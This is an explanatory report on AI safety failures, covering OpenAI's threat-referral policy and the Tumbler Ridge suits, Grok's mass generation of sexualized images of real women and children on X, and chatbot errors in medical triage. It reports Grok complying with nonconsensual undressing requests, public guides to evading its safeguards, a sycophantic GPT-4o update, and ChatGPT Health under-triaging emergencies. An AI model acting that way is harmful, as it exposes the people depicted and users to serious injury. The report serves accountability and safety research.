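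OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in fall 2025 made it easier for the attacker to get violent content. OpenAI says she disliked the newer versions' cautious answers and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, making a chatbot safer may lead the users who most need monitoring to leave for other products, where the company can't see their conversations.

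On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations quoted in the complaints and briefs under seal. She ordered the plaintiffs to file public versions on December 8, with redactions only for practical instructions on weapons and references to third parties. The two sides have yet to argue over the complete logs. To keep the quoted conversations sealed, OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law limiting when online services may disclose people's messages. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

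### From an automated flag to a police referral

On April 28, 2026, the day before the families sued in California, OpenAI described how it handles potential violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a process with five main steps:

1. Automated systems analyze what users write and how they behave. These include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.
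2. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation or account in context, including patterns of behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit violence.
3. If the user has committed a bannable offense, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. Users can appeal.
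4. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it in more depth and assess the overall risk using structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this step for a limited number of cases.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. Mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases.

The police hear about a dangerous user only if every stage of the company's process works. Suppose automated systems flag 90% of dangerous users, reviewers escalate 80% of those, and investigators refer 70% of the cases that reach them. The police would then hear about half of the dangerous users. If the automated systems flagged 99% instead, the police would still hear about only 55%. In June 2025 OpenAI's detection and review worked well enough to lead to a ban, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed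 the outcome. The decision that mattered was whether to tell the police, which staff considered later.

To ban a user, staff need to decide whether the person's conversations broke the rules, but to refer them to the police, staff have to predict what the person will do. OpenAI wrote that most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user. But a ban, if it works, also prevents the company from seeing whether a fantasy is turning into a plan, so the time of the ban may be its last good opportunity to decide about a referral.

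### How the referral threshold changed

OpenAI had described its earlier criterion in a post on the day the Raines sued, in August 2025. Human reviewers could report a user to law enforcement if they judged the person an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger required | Imminent threat to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
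| What OpenAI does | May tell the police | Notifies the police |
| Need for an explicit plan | Not addressed | The user need not state the target, means and timing |
| Assessment | Human reviewer | Structured criteria, with expert help in difficult cases |

The most important change is to the evidence OpenAI requires. Someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot where, how and when it will happen, so a rule that required all three would miss many real plans.

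However, OpenAI's new criteria still include the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after the flag, and few people would call a danger eight months away imminent. But staff in June 2025 did not know the date and had to judge from the conversations how soon an attack might come. It is therefore unclear whether the new criteria would have led to a referral.

The law may partly explain the emphasis on imminence. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids the services it covers from volunteering people's messages to the government, except in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. If the Act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI may be freer to report less urgent cases. Requiring imminence also reduces false alarms, because many people who write about violence never act on it.

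### The October 2026 measures

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September and that it planned to start introducing new safeguards within weeks (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks. It will also give less practical information about weapons to users whom OpenAI's age prediction system classifies as under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. These limits will also affect students, historians and hunters' children with ordinary questions. The age prediction system has mistaken some minors for adults.

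ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on hurting another person. This prevents the chatbot from going along with the fantasy over hundreds of messages, when its safeguards may weaken. But it also removes a chance for the chatbot to encourage the person to get help.

Finally, OpenAI promised a public safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI said the reports would include anonymized examples and data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo points out that the company did not commit to publishing specific figures, such as referrals by country, bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends.

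#### What the referral count leaves out

Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week, or one per quarter for every six million weekly users. OpenAI gave no figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose after it changed its criteria. It also didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many were mistaken.

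An accurate system and a very inaccurate one could both produce 200 referrals. Suppose 200 users had real plans for violence during the quarter and 150 of the referrals concerned them. Precision and recall would both be 75%. If 1,000 users had real plans and only 20 of the referrals concerned them, precision would be 10% and recall 2%.

OpenAI publishes more detail about government requests for user data than about its own referrals. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI says it received 75 requests for the content of conversations or accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases, affecting 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. In the first half of 2026, content requests rose to 146 and emergency requests to 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI could publish a similar table for its referrals without identifying anyone.

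#### A disputed arrest in Brazil

OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that referrals were disrupting violent plots. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Police accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

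Authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says the man is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had written, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators lacked replies that could show whether the conversation was fiction, whether the chatbot encouraged him, or whether he had backed away from the idea.

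If the man intended to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life. If he did not, he lost nearly two months of his freedom and contact with his child because of something he wrote to a chatbot. It is hard to measure whether any referral succeeded, because the absence of an attack is consistent with both possibilities. This case cannot be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter. The man's detention began around June 20, 54 days before August 13, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter began.

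### The case for a duty to warn

OpenAI makes these referrals under its own policy. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want a court to find that the company had a legal duty to warn the police. British Columbia passed special statutes for its past suits against tobacco and opioid companies, but its case against OpenAI relies on California common law, beginning with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

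In *Tarasoff*, a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later passed a law limiting therapists' liability to cases where the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person.

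OpenAI's position resembles a therapist's in some ways. People confide in ChatGPT, and the company may learn of a danger that nobody else knows about. Trained staff had reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and judged it serious enough to ban. Calling the police would have been a very small burden on OpenAI compared with the harm the call might have prevented.

British Columbia also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats but did so carelessly, and that the company supplied ChatGPT to someone it knew was dangerous. The province further accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which would require proof of what the company actually knew. Parminder Kumar Sharma notes that no court has applied a *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company.

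### OpenAI's answer in court

In September OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, because the victims, police officers, mental health providers and much of the evidence are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The province itself has chosen to sue in California.

On December 7 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert law enforcement. It said it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that psychotherapists have when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

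The comparison with therapists has weaknesses. A therapist meets a patient in person, has clinical training and can ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's reviewers have only the text and may not know whether the user owns a gun or is writing fiction. The California Supreme Court also declined to extend a professional's duties to church counselors in *Nally*, though that case concerned suicide rather than violence against others.

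The requirement of an identifiable victim may be a larger obstacle in the Tumbler Ridge case than in cases where chat logs name people, which are much closer to *Tarasoff*. In a separate California suit, a woman alleges that OpenAI failed to warn people named in her stalker's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She says the company had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity.

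Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs would have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist had notified the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. A court in the Tumbler Ridge cases would have to consider what Canadian police could lawfully have done in June 2025 with a report about violent conversations, and whether any action they took would still have had an effect the following February.

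### Objections to a duty to warn

Opponents of a legal duty worry about privacy. People tell chatbots things they would never post in public, and a company that could be liable for missing a threat has a reason to read more of their conversations and keep them longer. A narrower duty could apply only after trained staff have read a conversation and found a serious danger. Because OpenAI's staff already read flagged conversations, this narrower duty would add less surveillance than a duty to search for threats.

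If companies must report only the threats they know about, a company can avoid this narrow duty by not looking for threats. British Columbia's argument about public promises would give companies another reason not to look, because a company that never promised to monitor for threats could not be accused of doing it carelessly. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring, but users would lose some privacy.

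Another objection is that police would investigate innocent people. In the earlier example of a classifier for planned violence, only about one flag in a thousand was correct. Human review removes many of the mistakes, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to tell the police. As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators examine 5,000 accounts in a quarter and 100 belong to people who will attack somebody.

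| Threshold for referral | Total referrals | Future attackers referred | Future attackers missed | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Low | 2,000 | 90 | 10 | 1,910 |

If the threshold is lowered, the police learn about 40 more attackers, but also about 1,760 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 44 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that ratio if the police only had a quiet conversation with those reported, but not if they broke down their doors. A law that punished companies only for missed attacks would push them toward the lower threshold, however the police responded.

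The threat of a referral may also stop people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may keep them secret if telling a chatbot could lead to a police referral, much as some teenagers hide self-harm from health professionals. And if half of all dangerous users stopped writing about their plans, the system would catch about half as many of them, however good its classifier was. Nobody yet knows how many people would stay silent, but a company could reduce the number by stating clearly that dark thoughts and violent fiction do not lead to a referral.

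### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law already requires online companies that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports on to law enforcement. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. That is more than 300 times the number of police referrals it announced for the third quarter.

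The figure counts reports, not offenders. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The number also depends on how thoroughly the company searches.

This duty is easier to define than a duty to report threats of violence, because the material is illegal. A reviewer has to judge what an image shows, and hash matching can recognize copies of images that investigators have already identified. The words of a threat are often lawful, so the reviewer has to predict what someone will do. Abuse reports also go to a single national organization that knows how to sort them, whereas a threat may come from any country and the company must work out which police force to contact. In the Brazilian case, the information went through the FBI and a government ministry before local police could act.

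The American law does not require companies to search for abuse material, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government ordered a company to search its users' files, the company could count as an agent of the state, and courts might then exclude the evidence it found. A duty to search for violent threats would raise the same problem.

### What Canada has proposed

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would set rules for chatbots as well as social media and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December, and Marc Miller, the responsible minister, had cited Tumbler Ridge there in support of it.

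Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, chatbot companies would have a "duty to act responsibly". If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a suitable crisis service, available at that moment, where they could talk to a human being. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage violence or manipulate users to keep them emotionally attached.

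The clauses that define this duty do not require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had recommended professional help to the Tumbler Ridge attacker more than 500 times. An interruption and a live crisis worker might have had more effect than another recommendation, but the attacker could still have ignored them, and neither would have alerted the police.

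Bill C-34 would require social media companies to disclose how often they notify police about threats to life and their criteria for doing so, if they have any. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*. This would let outsiders compare companies, whereas the October announcement does not give enough information to assess even OpenAI.

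British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She has separately asked federal ministers to amend the Criminal Code so that people can be held responsible for what AI systems do.

Critics think the bill already goes too far. An Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot rules argues that the obligations are unclear, and that penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue would give companies a strong incentive to avoid breaking them. One likely result would be a chatbot that interrupts every ambiguous remark about violence. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill may affect.

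## Grok's sexualized images of real people on X

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users had the chatbot Grok alter photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results on X, where anyone could see them. Independent estimates range from 1.8 million to 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, depending on what the researchers counted. As at Tumbler Ridge, many of the people harmed had not been using the chatbot. But here the chatbot made the harmful material itself, and other users could see the requests and copy them.

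At the time, the businessman Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both made Grok and owned X. Another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, now owns xAI.

### How the episode began

Users can ask Grok's public account on X to answer questions or edit pictures. In December 2025, xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). Musk then announced that people could use Grok to edit any image on X with one click. Use rose sharply on December 29, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) reported in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*.

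On December 31 Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A rule against nudity doesn't prevent this kind of abuse, because the harm often comes from the lack of consent, which a classifier can't detect from the image. The same swimsuit image could be a joke between friends, an advertisement or harassment.

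According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), internal documents suggest that xAI's team for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. At the height of the episode, Grok was posting over 400,000 images a day. Three people who each looked at one image every five seconds for eight hours would have seen about 17,000, so only automated safeguards could have kept up.

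### How public requests spread the abuse

On X, which has hundreds of millions of users, Grok posted the images in public replies, often under the original photograph. The woman in the picture, her followers and strangers could all see the altered version. Each reply also showed other users that Grok would produce such images and how to word the request. In a private chat, by contrast, only the user sees the output, and other people have to find out for themselves what the chatbot will do.

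A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, the Guardian reported. Nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on what to write and suggested changes to Grok's results.

Multiplying a chatbot's failure rate by its number of users gives a good estimate of total failures when the rate is stable. Here, users imitated one another, so each case made further cases more likely. Suppose users make 1,000 abusive images on the first day, and every 100 images lead viewers to make 130 more the next day. After ten days, they would be making about 13,800 a day. If every 100 images led to only 80 more, the daily number would fall to about 107. A company can therefore stop this kind of growth without blocking every abusive request, for example by hiding the results from other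 users.

It is hard to tell how much of the actual growth came from imitation, because users were learning from each other at about the same time as the one-click button made editing easier and Musk's post advertised it. The resulting collection of images was far larger than earlier collections of such material. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

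### Counting the images

Because the images were public, outsiders could measure the problem without xAI's help, which they can't do for private ChatGPT conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The group used an AI tool to find sexualized images, which it defined as realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids.

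The tool identified 12,995 sexualized images, or 65% of the sample. Using a separate AI-assisted process, the Center found 101 sexualized images of children, or 0.5% of the sample, and its staff checked by eye that the person in each was clearly under 18. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, which gives estimated totals of 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 of children.

The sample was large enough that the first total has little sampling error, with a 95% confidence range of about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

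Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. The Center reports an F1 score of 95%, a kind of average of precision and recall. If both were 95%, the false positives and the missed images would cancel out. But a precision of 92% and a recall of 98% would give nearly the same F1 score and a true total of about 2.8 million, while a precision of 98% and a recall of 92% would give a total of about 3.2 million.

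The Center's definition of a sexualized image is broad enough to include an adult in ordinary swimwear. Its researchers did not examine users' requests or the original pictures, so they could not tell how many images lacked consent or how many began as photographs of real people. Vergnolle describes the 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category is broader, and its researchers tried to avoid viewing such material.

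Two other groups counted independently.

| Researchers | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| The New York Times | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |

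The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then had people check a selection. Applying its conservative estimate of 41% to 4.4 million images gave 1.8 million sexualized images of women. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, found a similar share. In its count, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which is about 43% of all images. Musk's company had sued the Center in 2023 over its earlier research on X, so the agreement between the Times and AI Forensics counts is useful evidence that the problem was roughly this large.

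The number of images of children is less certain. AI Forensics manually identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, at most 0.15% of its sample. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images. AI Forensics studied an earlier period and used a narrower definition, so its result doesn't contradict the Center's estimate of 23,000, but the gap is a reason to treat that estimate as rough.

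### From the first warnings to containment

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3 users were complaining in large numbers and Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." Because the chatbot itself had posted this, it was unclear whether anyone at xAI had approved it.

On January 5 AI Forensics published its first results, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until January 9 to respond. On January 6 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the highest engagement in the network's history. Bier did not mention the images, but the record came while the abuse was going on.

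X first restricted Grok's image tools on January 8 (January 9, according to the Center) by limiting them to paying users. The number of images then fell sharply, according to Conger and colleagues. A fee deters people who are only copying a trend, but anyone willing to pay can still use the tool. In *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), AI Forensics criticized X for making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

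On January 14, X stopped everyone, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked newly generated images of this kind in countries where they are illegal.

These limits helped. The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13–14, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). But Grok was producing about 35,000 images a day before Musk's post, and 10% of that would still be 3,500. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

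The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could make far more explicit images in private. Many earlier images remained online. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the sample was representative, about 6,800 such images were still accessible. Some images could still be reached even after X removed the posts containing them.

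xAI took about 11 days to contain the problem on X, counting from the first widely reported warnings on January 3, or 16 days from the surge on December 29. The Times estimated that Grok was posting an average of 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so it may have posted about a million in the five days before the first restriction. By comparison, OpenAI finished withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within five days of starting to release it. xAI could have acted faster by switching off image editing while it worked on a narrower fix.

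There is no clear date when the problem was contained across Grok as a whole. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to evading the safeguards were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok still let users generate child sexual abuse material, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). Reuters also found that Grok would sexualize pictures of people even when users told it that the people pictured had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

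Such tests show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. When the most explicit use takes place in a private app, outsiders can no longer randomly sample it, so they cannot tell whether the total has fallen as much as the public data suggest.

### xAI's defense

The company has consistently blamed users. In early January, X's Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

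In November, SpaceX's AI subsidiary said abusers had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections and kept testing them as abusers changed tactics.

Users getting around the rules does not explain most of what happened in January, when Grok routinely agreed to put people in revealing clothes. The guides that Wired found show that some users did try to get around them, and people who sexualize a classmate's photograph are responsible for what they do. But punishing users comes after the harm and is slow when there are millions of images. It might work better if a few accounts make a large share of them. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* recommends watching high-volume users with a history of sexualized requests.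 Six of the 20 most prolific Grok users it examined had joined X in 2025, so checking only new accounts would have missed most of that group.

Musk also appealed to free expression, complaining that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. This argument is strongest against blocking a whole service, which would also cut off lawful conversation. Even X's limit on revealing clothing rules out some harmless uses, such as Musk's picture of himself. The argument is much weaker as a defense of sexualized images of children, or of private individuals who have asked for the images to stop, because a company can refuse to make these without restricting anyone's opinions.

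*Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. The Center's estimate doesn't disprove this, because its definition includes children in swimwear or underwear. The later Canadian findings more directly challenge the company's claim that its protections work.

### Investigations and lawsuits

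Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide from around January 12, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). A national block can reduce abuse by people in that country, but it cannot stop people abroad from altering photos of the country's residents.

Other authorities opened investigations, but these have progressed much more slowly than the images spread. None of those described below had led to a publicly known fine or finding over the Grok images by early December 2026.

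| Authority | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | January 12 | Open, now limited to illegal content |
| European Commission | January 26 | Open |
| California | January | No publicly known result |
| Virginia and Oregon | November 23 | Lawsuits recently filed |

Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and protected people in Britain from it. Ofcom (2026) called X's January 14 measures a "welcome development" but kept the case open. In October, it set aside the child-protection part of the case without reaching a conclusion, after X fixed a problem Ofcom had found: some accounts without age verification could view pornography. That problem was not directly related to the Grok reports (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

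If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It could then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, but the court must find this proportionate. In February Ofcom (2026) described limits on how far Britain's Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots. The duties at issue in this case cover services where users encounter each other's content, so they fit Grok's public replies on X better than images that someone makes alone in an app.

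The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). When the case opened, an official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*). The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for breaking transparency rules (Crowdfund Insider, *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions*, 2026).

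Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The case may therefore depend partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle argues that each version of Grok is either part of the network or a related system that X should have assessed. If platforms could leave such systems out of their assessments, they could add a risky feature without having to examine it.

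A separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* mentions the California inquiry. Two other US states, Virginia and Oregon, have sued under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and promoted a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. Oregon accuses them of misrepresenting Grok's safety and hiding known risks. Like the states' suits against OpenAI, these suits focus on what the companies told the public.

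Three teenage victims in Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual images, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. SpaceX estimated its legal risks related to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market launch, Clubic reported.

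## Health and voting questions: ordinary errors in a very large number of answers

A chatbot can do harm with an answer that looks normal, such as a wrong voter registration deadline, or advice to wait until the next day to see a doctor about a condition that needs hospital care that night. These errors are less shocking than Grok's images and harder to count, because they occur in private conversations and users usually believe them. They become a public problem when hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot questions they might once have taken to a search engine, a helpline or a doctor.

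### How many people ask about health

In January 2026, more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number above 300 million by July, or roughly 30% of ChatGPT's weekly audience. These questions cover diet, exercise and insurance as well as symptoms, and neither post gives the share that concern anything urgent.

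On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". More than 260 physicians had advised the company on what makes a health answer helpful or harmful, including how urgently it should tell users to see a clinician.

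At first, only a small group of users had access to ChatGPT Health. On July 23, OpenAI began offering it to all logged-in adults in the United States. By then, OpenAI had learned that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so it now lets users bring their connected records into ordinary chats. Any test of ChatGPT Health as it stood in January therefore covers only a small part of the health advice ChatGPT was giving.

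### Good models, poor results for the people using them

A model can contain a lot of medical knowledge and still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized experiment at the University of Oxford with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

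The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group did about equally well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, that would mean about 47% of the control group did.

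In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario, partly because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only some of the necessary details. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, about half of the participants left it out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

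Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One model response correctly advised emergency care, and the other told the person to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain may describe it more fully or panic. The finding that exam questions and simulated patients are poor guides to results with real people is likely to hold for longer. Models that scored above 80% on medical exam questions sometimes produced scores below 20% with real people. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results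 on each scenario barely predicted those of real people. The tests with simulated teenagers and people in crisis may have the same weakness.

### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York began testing whether it told people with emergencies to go to the hospital. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms alone and once with added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down or exaggerated the problem. In each of the 960 resulting responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within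 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

The main finding was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended a doctor's visit in 65% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home.

The 52% figure comes from only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Of the 33 errors, 28 occurred in the 32 responses about asthma. In one of them, ChatGPT Health correctly identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but concluded that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. In 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it never recommended too little urgency. The error rate across all six situations was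 17%, but that average is also misleading, because ChatGPT Health nearly always failed on asthma, sometimes failed on ketoacidosis and never failed on the other four. A reviewer made a similar point in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), adding that 960 responses overstate the amount of testing when most of the variations barely affect the answer.

The researchers also found that a banner directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared unpredictably. When one patient wrote of having thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses if the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 if it also included normal lab results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, only four of the 14 versions triggered the banner. This finding is easier to act on than the 52% figure, because normal lab results have no bearing on whether someone needs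 a crisis line.

OpenAI welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how the product works, according to Digital Health Insights. The company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions, whereas the test used single messages. The researchers replied that their messages were clear and well organized, and that real patients would give worse information. The Oxford transcripts partly support the researchers, since only seven of the 16 people who began with incomplete information mentioned further symptoms later.

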